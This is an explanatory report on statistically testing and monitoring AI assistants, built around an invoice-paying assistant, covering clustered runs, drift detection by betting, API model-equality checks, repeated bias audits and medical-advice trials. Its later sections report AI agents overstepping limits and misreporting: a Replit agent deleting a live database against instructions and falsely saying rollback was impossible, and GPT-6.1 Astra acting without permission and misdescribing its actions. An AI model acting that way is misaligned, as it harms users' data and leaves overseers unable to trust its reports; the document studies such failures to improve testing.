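Here *m* is the number of runs per wording, and *ρ* measures how alike runs of the same wording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In this example *ρ* is about 0.5, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Running the same ten wordings thousands of times would hardly help, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 10/*ρ*, which is also about 20.

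The effect of clustering varies a lot between tests. Miller found that it made the standard error three times as large on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, but only 1.1 times as large on another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school maths problems made by putting new names and numbers into templates. A small model's score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

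Published results don't always make clear the unit being counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. That number would be closer to what users experience.

Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. The problem is worst when no run fails, because every cluster then has zero failures and the clustered standard error is also zero. Suppose one wording in ten made the assistant fail half the time. Its true failure rate would be 5%, but about 35% of tests with ten wordings would include none of the bad ones. If such a test had 300 runs and none failed, the tester would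 report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate *ρ* from earlier tests and widen the interval accordingly. On the maths problems, this brought the intervals' success rate back to between 93% and 98%. A simpler solution for the Acme claim is to draw 300 different requests at random from those staff have sent and run each once. Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether a particular request is risky.

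### Did the answers change?

Sometimes a tester wants to know whether a change to the request or the model affects the assistant's answers at all. Asking once before the change and once after can't settle this, since answers vary by chance anyway. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. Its null hypothesis is that the change has no effect. With 20 answers to each version, it works like this:

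1. Collect 20 answers to the original request and 20 to the changed one.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to score how similar any two answers are.
3. Compare the original answers with each other, which gives 190 similarity scores and shows how much answers vary by chance. Then compare each original answer with each changed one, which gives 400 more.
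4. Measure the distance between the two sets of scores. This is the *effect size*, and it is zero if the two sets have the same distribution.
5. Shuffle all 40 answers, split them at random into two groups of 20, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.

If the change has no effect, the real grouping is another random split. The *p*-value is therefore the share of all groupings, including the real one, whose distance is at least as large as the observed distance. If 19 of 999 shuffles produce a distance that large, the *p*-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999), or 0.02. Shuffling reuses the answers already collected, so the tester doesn't have to pay for new ones.

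In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question, then asked it again after an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected only non-medical roles to change the answers. The table gives the effect sizes for three of the nine models, with an asterisk where the *p*-value was below 0.05.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
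| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.14 |

The two GPT models roughly match the expectation, while Gemma does the opposite. These are old models, and the pattern is fragile. Testing eight roles raises the risk of a false positive, and at least two of GPT-3.5's three significant results would no longer be significant under the stricter threshold that Rauba and colleagues suggest for multiple tests. The choice of embedding model matters even more. When the researchers tried three others, all eight roles produced statistically significant changes, including the doctor. The comedian and the child still had much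 larger effects than the medical roles, so the effect size was more informative than the *p*-value.

A test can just as easily miss an effect. With prompts of 800 tokens or more, none of the roles produced a significant change. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a high *p*-value as "no detectable semantic shift", which is weaker than saying the answers are the same.

### Changing the wording and changing the meaning

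For an assistant that understands requests, rewording a request without changing its meaning should leave the action unchanged, and changing the meaning should change the action when the new meaning calls for a different one. In the Acme case, a tester could use these messages:

| Message | Correct action |
|---|---|
| "Pay the Acme invoice that came this morning" | Pay 1,200 euros |
| "Please settle today's invoice from Acme" | Pay 1,200 euros |
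| "Pay the overdue Acme invoice" | Pay 12,000 euros |
| "Pay the Acme invoice" | Ask which one |

The tester should compare actions in the payment log instead of the wording of replies. An embedding model may well score "I've paid Acme 1,200 euros" and "I've paid Acme 12,000 euros" as similar because the sentences are nearly identical. The shuffling test also works on actions if the tester measures distance as the difference in the share of runs that end in each action.

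Rewordings need checking because small changes can alter a request. "Settle up with Acme" might mean paying both invoices. *AgentDiff* (2026), a study of agents given reworded tasks, used a second language model to check paraphrases and accepted a paraphrase only if correct solutions to it and to the original gave the same answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had each paraphrase checked for meaning, constraints and natural English, and its authors also read 50 of them. For the accounts assistant, the obvious check is to ask staff which invoice they would expect each version to refer to.

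Passing the rewording test alone is weak evidence that an assistant understands the user. An assistant that always pays the oldest invoice passes, as does one that always asks a question. Even an assistant that picks an invoice at random passes, because the wording doesn't affect how often it picks each one. All three ignore what the user said about which invoice to pay, and detecting this requires changing the meaning of the request.

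An assistant can also pass the rewording test because the test was run too few times. Suppose the assistant asks which invoice to pay in 90% of runs with one wording and 70% with another. A standard test would usually miss this difference with 20 runs of each wording, but would almost always detect it with 200. A tester who wants to show that wording doesn't matter should therefore set a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within it.

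Rauba and colleagues changed details in descriptions of patients at risk of heart disease and tested whether the answers of smaller and older models shifted. Some changes, such as a different name, shouldn't affect the treatment advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. With the threshold set so that 5% of the irrelevant changes counted as effects, they detected an effect from only 23% of the relevant changes in the best model, Mistral-7B, and 4% in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's answers therefore shifted detectably about as often for a detail that mattered as for one that didn't.

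An assistant could pass the meaning test by paying the larger invoice whenever it sees the word "overdue", as long as it handled the other messages in the table properly. The tester should add a message such as "Pay this morning's Acme invoice, not the overdue one", which contains the word but asks for the smaller payment.

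## Detecting change, and how long a test result stays valid

Suppose the assistant passes its test and starts making real payments. To find out whether it gets worse, the firm sends it ten dummy requests every working day. Each evening, someone calculates a *p*-value from all the runs so far and raises an alarm if it is below 5%.

Repeating a test with a 5% false alarm rate as runs accumulate will produce too many false alarms. The 5% applies to a single check, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and every further check is another chance for random variation to look like a problem. With ten evenly spaced checks, a standard two-sided test raises a false alarm about 19% of the time, and if the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

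### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* measures evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. One way to get an e-value is to bet pretend money against the null hypothesis and see how much you win.

The firm is now looking for evidence of a problem, so its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is 2% or less. It starts with a stake of 1 euro and bets that the rate has risen to 6%. After each run, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at 6%, divided by its probability at 2%:

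- A failure multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.02 = 3.
- A success multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96.

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the firm loses money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the rate is above 2%. For example, five failures in 50 runs give

3<sup>5</sup> × (0.94/0.98)<sup>45</sup> ≈ 37

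The firm raises an alarm when its stake reaches 20 euros. If it always stopped betting at that point and had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, it would end up with more than its starting 1 euro on average, which is impossible in a fair bet. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the firm checks the results and however long it continues. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality.

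If the true failure rate is 6%, the alarm sounds after about 130 runs on average, or 13 working days. But if it has risen only to 3%, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The firm can guard against this by betting 50 cents on 3% and 50 cents on 6%, then adding up the winnings. As in the original test, each run needs a new request drawn at random.

The same approach helps with the original test, where one failure in 149 runs left the firm unable to support its claim or to add more runs. This time the null hypothesis is that the rate is 2% or more, and the firm bets on 0.5%. Each success multiplies the stake by about 1.015 and each failure divides it by 4. The firm needs 198 runs without a failure, compared with 149 in the fixed test. If one run fails, the firm can continue, and will reach 20 euros after 290 runs in total if there are no more failures. Being able to continue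 requires more runs than a fixed test that allowed one failure from the start, which would need only 236.

A long-running bet can also lose so much money that it becomes slow to detect a change. If the assistant fails in 1% of its first 1,000 runs, the firm will have less than a trillionth of a euro left. If the failure rate then jumped to 6%, the alarm would take more than 1,200 further runs to sound. The firm can avoid this by starting a new 1-euro bet every month while the old ones continue. If it sets each alarm at 240 euros instead of 20, the chance that any of a year's 12 bets ever gives a false alarm is at most 12/240, or 5%. A new bet then takes about 220 runs to detect a failure rate of 6%.

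### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The simple bet needs a failure rate to bet on. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a more general version, which learns how to bet by comparing a model's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. It works in rounds:

1. Send the same prompt to the earlier model and the current one.
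2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as how toxic it is.
3. Use a small neural network, trained on the previous rounds, to turn each score into a number φ between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(earlier model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses.
5. Sound the alarm if the stake has reached 20. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and start another round.

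The network is trained to give higher numbers to scores typical of the earlier model. Suppose ε is zero. If the earlier model's answer gets 0.2 and the current model's gets −0.2, the stake is multiplied by 1.4. If the numbers are reversed, it is multiplied by 0.6. When the two models behave alike, these outcomes are equally likely, so the bet is fair. The network learns only from previous rounds, so it can't adjust a bet after seeing the result.

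In the Acme case, the score could be 1 if the assistant pays without asking and 0 otherwise. The firm would need to save the current model's results on a large set of requests, because it may not be able to run that model later.

The tolerance lets the tester ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ that any network of the permitted kind could find. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e<sup>ε</sup>, which never exceeds 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. If the distance is greater than ε, the test will eventually detect the change, provided the network learns well enough.

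Choosing ε is hard because a distance of 0.004 means little to most people. In one experiment, the researchers set ε to the distance they measured when they changed only a model's sampling settings, such as how much randomness it used. In another, they used the distance produced by adding example translations to the prompt.

To test detection, the researchers removed the safety training from three small open models and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the least changed versions within 2,000 prompts and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

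They also trained Llama on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five resulting models became more toxic, and with a small tolerance the test detected every increase. The most toxic model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less. A firm that retrains an assistant to write better invoices shouldn't assume that the assistant's other behaviour will stay the same.

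The translation experiments show the effect of the tolerance. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 8B's translation score from 0.168 to 0.177. A specialised multilingual model scored 0.297, and the test nearly always detected the difference within 100 prompts. With larger models, the examples alone raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, close to the multilingual model's 0.123. The test found no difference beyond the tolerance there in up to 600 prompts.

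Richter and colleagues also ran an ordinary test, checking it after every 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs on two of the three models, while their betting test gave them in 4.2%, 0% and 0% of runs on the three models. Each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is just two false alarms. The case for the betting test therefore depends on the mathematics rather than on this comparison.

The method is poor at finding rare, isolated changes because they hardly affect the scores. Random errors in the scores mostly just slow detection, but if the scoring doesn't check which account a payment comes from, adding more prompts won't reveal payments from the wrong account.

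### Is the API serving the model it names?

Most firms reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. The model's name in the firm's records stays the same even if the provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, adds a hidden watermark to its text, or gets a setting wrong.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, show how to check for this from the outside. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the API, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same piece of text. It then calculates

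distance = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The tester can get a *p*-value by shuffling the answers between the two sets, as in the test for whether rewording a request changes an assistant's answers.

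In simulations, the test typically detected lower precision or a watermark 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 API services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the services differed from the versions Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The paper discloses this and reports that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

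A difference doesn't mean the API's version is worse. On programming problems, the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy, so an assistant could fail this test and still handle invoices well, or pass it and handle them badly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow" APIs, which claim to give access to well-known models, and found that one API's GPT-5 differed from the official version. The paper warns that passing wouldn't guarantee that an API is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

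For closed models such as GPT-5, an outsider has no copy of the weights to compare with. A firm can still save answers from the API today and compare them with next month's. This would show whether the service has changed, but not whether it was running the right model to begin with.

### Two versions of GPT-4

The best-known early evidence that such changes matter is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June. GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

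Half the numbers in the test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 scored about 50% by saying "not prime" almost every time, which doesn't necessarily mean it had become worse at mathematics. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning when told to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Prompts that had worked in March no longer had the same effect. An accounts assistant could change in the same way if an update made it ignore an instruction to ask before paying.

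Some disagreement between versions is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2023 models gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The change between GPT-4 versions was far larger. The same paper cites a more recent test of ChatGPT-5, run twice under the same API name. In the two months between runs, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

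### An audit repeated after a year

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked how such changes affect a test result that someone already relies on. The study ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 API calls in total. In each call, a model read a pitch for a start-up, decided whether to invest and named an amount. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half less prestigious universities in the same countries.

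Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. *Version drift* occurs when a provider changes how it serves a model but keeps the name, for example by introducing new safety filters or default settings. *Product drift* occurs when the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. The table shows what happened to the four models in the first audit. The premium is the difference between the average amounts for founders from elite and other universities, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary.

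| Model in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in 2025 | Premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 0.47 | 0.37 (same name); 0.34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | 0.42 | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host withdrew it from the service Facchini used in May 2026 | 0.24 | 0.77 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
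| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.51 (Mistral Large 2512) |

Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. (The study takes no position on whether the premium is unfair, since investors might have economic reasons for it.)

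The size and form of the premium were much less stable. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave elite founders about 30,400 euros more than others. In its successor, that gap fell to 9,400 euros, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk. The Acme test has a similar weakness. If a new model stopped paying without asking but started offering the owner the wrong invoices to choose from, the firm's failure rate would fall.

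The evidence for version drift is weaker. GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in both years, and a joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, showed a change in the overall pattern (*p* = 0.005). But none of the nine changed significantly by itself under the study's stricter test. Facchini also kept no record of which model answered in 2025, so OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model.

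Random variation is another possible explanation. GPT-4.1's premium barely moved in the five weeks between the two 2026 audits, which suggests that the yearly change was real. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run. Each 2026 model had at most one repeat, which is not enough to show how much results normally vary.

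### What carries over to the next model

Facchini argues that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learn from similar data, whereas an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The bias can therefore persist after the evidence about its size is out of date. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and it is based on one kind of task, so it needs testing elsewhere.

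The distinction still helps the firm decide what to keep when a model changes. The 17 models in AgentAbstain were, on average, better at acting than at holding back when they should. If that is a general tendency, the firm has good reason to keep a confirmation step for large payments whichever model it uses. But the 2% claim depends on the size of the failure rate, and the old model's result can't show that the new model's rate is below the limit.

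### When to test again

New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. A yearly audit is easy to plan and enforce, and a regulator can see at once whether it is late. But three of the four models in Facchini's first audit were gone within nine months.

Facchini instead recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes. This spends the effort where it is most likely to be needed, but the firm has to know about the change. After 8 October 2026, for example, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's responses didn't mention it. Facchini also found that no provider's standard contract promised to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes to it. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement although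 their published policies said six. (OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.)

Facchini proposes that every response state which model produced it. Storing that record costs a firm almost nothing, and it would reveal most replacements. It wouldn't reveal all version drift, because Claude's results changed while the recorded model name stayed the same. Choosing a fixed, dated version doesn't rule out drift either. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions won't change, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. A firm that stays on a fixed version also misses improvements, and must move when the provider retires it.

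Another option is to audit many models at once, so that the findings still apply after the firm replaces its model. This is expensive, as the audit of six models and six pitches took 194,400 calls. The results also describe a general tendency rather than the failure rate of the firm's own assistant.

The firm needs the daily dummy requests to detect unannounced changes. Ten per working day come to about 2,500 runs a year, compared with 300 for a single yearly test. If the failure rate jumps to 6% the day after the yearly test, and the firm has 1,000 ambiguous requests a year, the assistant would make about 60 payments without asking before the next test. With the daily requests and a new bet every month, the firm would usually discover the problem within two months, after about ten such payments. Whether this is worth 2,200 extra runs depends on what each run costs and how much harm a wrong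 payment does.

The daily check measures only one failure rate, so the firm should run the full set of tests after an alarm or a change the provider announces. It should also run them after changing its own system prompt, harness or tools. Until the new configuration passes, the harness can hold every payment for the owner to confirm.

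## High-stakes assistants: health advice and irreversible actions

How much testing an assistant needs depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. A misunderstanding does little harm if the user notices it and can correct it. It is more serious when nobody can undo the result, when the user can't tell that the answer is wrong, or when there is too little time to correct it. A wrong payment may be hard to recover, but the user can at least compare it with the invoice. Someone with a brain bleed who follows advice to lie down has no similar way to check the advice and may not be able to ask again.

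The direction of an error also matters, and a single error rate doesn't show it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which examines a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, notes that understating urgency can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while overstating it mostly leads to unnecessary care.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, argues that patients also have few independent ways to check medical advice. For example, in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written the way patients write them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

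### The same models with and without a user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and decided what care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

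Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using those models managed less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The gap was much larger for naming a relevant condition:

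| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | About 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group did better than the last row, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

About 26 percentage points of the gap arose before the model replied, and at least 34 more arose between its replies and the participants' answers. So participants' failure to pick out or pass on what the model told them accounts for more of the gap than earlier problems do.

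The earlier loss occurred because participants left things out and models misinterpreted what they were told, but the percentages can't separate these two causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the opening message lacked information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes about half the mistakes to users, but an incomplete opening message isn't the same as a mistake. The models also mishandled good information. When two participants described nearly identical symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

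The later loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Someone without medical training can't easily tell which item on a list matters, so it would be unfair to blame them. Teach-back might have helped, because it would have shown what each person had taken from the conversation.

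Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. A firm that tests its accounts assistant only with a simulated owner could likewise get results that don't reflect how the assistant performs with real owners.

The trial is limited because it took place in 2024, with models that are now old, and used invented medical problems. CNA quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the models now in ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions. They may well be, but the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, so better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problems in the models' exchanges with users.

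### Asking for what the patient left out

Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned people to five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. One left users to decide what to mention, while the others asked follow-up questions and were on average 27.57% more accurate. Accuracy was 77.51% with questions clinicians had defined in advance and 72.07% with questions the model chose, a difference that was not statistically significant.

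Without such a design, current models are poor at matching their advice to the information they have so far. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives 11 models a patient's details bit by bit and scores the recommendation at each stage. Its main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 score across the types of recommendation, so rare types count as much as common ones. The models scored 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 without instructions on how to do the task, and 46.9 to 63.4 with a short one. The instruction made them more likely to recommend care, but not necessarily at the right moment. Several missed fewer people who needed a professional but referred more who didn't. CARE-Bench doesn't directly measure whether a model asks for missing details, but a model that fails to detect that they are missing will struggle to time its advice.

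*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is more encouraging. Google offered the study to 5,960 US adults through its health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Participants who used an agent were also more likely than chatbot users to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

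Feeling prepared is weaker evidence that an assistant helped than making a better decision. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, answering an assistant's questions made people feel better understood but also less careful. A doctor can also catch a mistake at an appointment, while someone deciding whether to call an ambulance doesn't have that check.

These newer trials disagree with Bean and colleagues less than they seem to, because Bean's participants had to lead the conversation, while the better assistants in the newer trials led it. But everyone in the newer trials used some kind of AI, so the results can't show that people do better with these assistants than with a search engine. There is even less evidence from ordinary clinics. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of which tested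 tools built on fixed rules rather than machine learning.

### Misread or disregarded?

An assistant that takes actions can do harm before the user has a chance to review them. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the user, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, lost data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent admitted breaking several instructions, including one to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

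An agent *misreads* an instruction when it follows a reading the user didn't intend, and *disregards* one when it acts against every reasonable reading. "Pay the Acme invoice" is easy to misread. Deleting a database without first showing Lemkin the change looks like disregard, because no reasonable reading of his instruction allows it.

The agent's confession is weak evidence, because models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. A log of the model's input would be better. If the harness had dropped the instruction to save space, or the model could not have known that its command would reach the live database, the cause would be missing information instead.

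Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects users whichever explanation is right, because it doesn't depend on the model understanding or following instructions.

The deletion also turned out to be reversible. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. People may not try to undo an action if they believe they can't, so the bank, rather than the assistant that made the transfer, should tell the owner of the Acme account how to cancel it.

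Models can also mention a problem without correcting it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested current models on writing programs to predict risks, including in child welfare, where a program can easily predict something other than what its users need to know. Without a hint, GPT-6 Astra mentioned this issue in 28 of 30 runs on one version of the child welfare task, but its program predicted the intended target in none of them. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the issue in every run and got the target right in 24. With a sentence of added context, all five models tested got the target right in all 30 runs, but this fix depends on someone knowing that the model needs the context.

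### A model that exceeded its authority

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It also didn't always tell users accurately what it had done.

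The decision shows that testing can stop the release of a model with these problems. But a firm can't tell from a standard the developer sets for all its users how often the model would exceed its authority in that firm's accounts.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Jain describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Training a model to persist may make it more likely to push past a limit. A firm that upgrades because the new model finishes more payments should therefore check whether it also asks less often.

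### Amounts heard wrongly

Voice assistants can also misunderstand a request by mishearing it. On a bad phone line, one might confuse "twelve hundred" with "twelve thousand."

Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, tested 12 voice systems on 213 tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Another program played the caller, and both sides spoke aloud. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to meet three conditions:

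- It left the database in exactly the right state.
- It kept sufficiently closely to its instructions, the company's policies and what the caller had said.
- It spoke important details correctly, such as amounts and confirmation codes.

An agent that skipped a required confirmation but happened to be right would pass a check of the database alone, and checking only the transcript would miss an agent that wrote "1,200 euros" but said something else. Standard measures of transcription accuracy can also mislead, because a confirmation code with one wrong character scores almost perfectly but doesn't work.

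No system scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and the quality of the conversation. Many were also inconsistent. The typical gap between the share of tasks a system passed at least once and the share it passed on every attempt was 0.44. For example, an agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 99% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but only a 51% chance of passing all three, which is the relevant figure for payments.

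Before an irreversible payment, a voice assistant should repeat the amount, payee and invoice number. It can still mispronounce the amount or mishear "no", so a large payment should need approval on a screen that shows the values in the pending payment request.

### The evidence a firm would need

The firm can now write down what it wants to know before letting the Acme assistant handle real money. Apart from the 2% limit used throughout, the limits here are examples. Each firm should choose its own based on the losses it can bear.

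| Behaviour | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking when two invoices fit and differ by at least 1,000 euros | 2% | Payment log from a dummy ledger |
| Asks which invoice when only one fits | 5% | Conversations from the same ledger |
| Reads payroll records or pays from the payroll account | 0.1% | Log of every tool call |
| Sends a payment that differs from the one approved | 0.1% | Comparison of approvals and payments |
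| Staff approve a payment the assistant has got wrong | 20% | Dummy confirmations with planted errors |

Each limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. It's cheaper and safer to give the assistant no access to payroll and have the harness release only the exact payment the owner approved. The firm then has to test those barriers, but it no longer depends on the model behaving correctly. The last row requires real staff, for the reasons Bean's trial showed.

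Requiring the assistant to pass every test doesn't raise the risk of wrongly approving it, because an assistant that breaks one limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But it does make the firm more likely to reject a good assistant. An assistant with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five. The firm needs larger tests to avoid repeatedly rejecting assistants it should use.

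Which payments need confirmation depends on the loss that confirmation prevents. Suppose that wrongly paying 12,000 euros is as bad as answering 40 questions, as before, and that the loss is proportional to the amount. Reading a confirmation takes a quarter as much effort as answering a question. If 1% of apparently clear payments are wrong and staff catch 80% of those, confirmation is worthwhile when

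0.01 × 0.80 × loss > 0.25

The loss must exceed about 31 units, or a payment of roughly 9,400 euros. If staff catch only 40%, the threshold doubles to 18,750 euros. The higher threshold means that the confirmation isn't working well, not that the firm should let more large payments through unchecked. A second person or a delay at the bank might work better.

Some payments need confirmation even when they are small, because the loss isn't proportional to the amount. Examples are a first payment to new bank details, a transfer the bank can't recall and any payment requested by voice on a poor line.

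Alarms from the daily dummy requests and changes to the system already trigger a new round of tests. Wrong payments should too, even if somebody stopped them just in time, and so should new uses, such as voice requests or a new type of supplier.

After a wrong payment, the firm should first find out whether the assistant misread the request, disregarded an instruction or lacked information. Otherwise the firm may add another question for the user when it needed a control that blocks such payments.

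### When every test passes

Suppose the assistant passes every test and the firm has 1,000 requests a year that fit two invoices. At the 2% limit, the assistant pays without asking in 20 of them and picks the wrong invoice in three. It asks in the other 980. If the owner picks the wrong invoice in 2% of answers, that adds about 20 wrong payments, so most of the year's total of about 23 would occur after the assistant had asked a good question.

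None of the five tests covers those 20. The confirmation may not catch them either, because an owner who has just chosen the wrong invoice will probably approve it. Some of the 20 would happen without an assistant, since an owner can also pick the wrong invoice in the bank's own app. To find out how many, the firm needs a control group that does the job in the usual way, as Bean's trial had.

With error rates this low, that comparison could take thousands of requests. Until a firm has run it, the firm can say that its assistant stays within certain limits, but not that its payments are safer than before.

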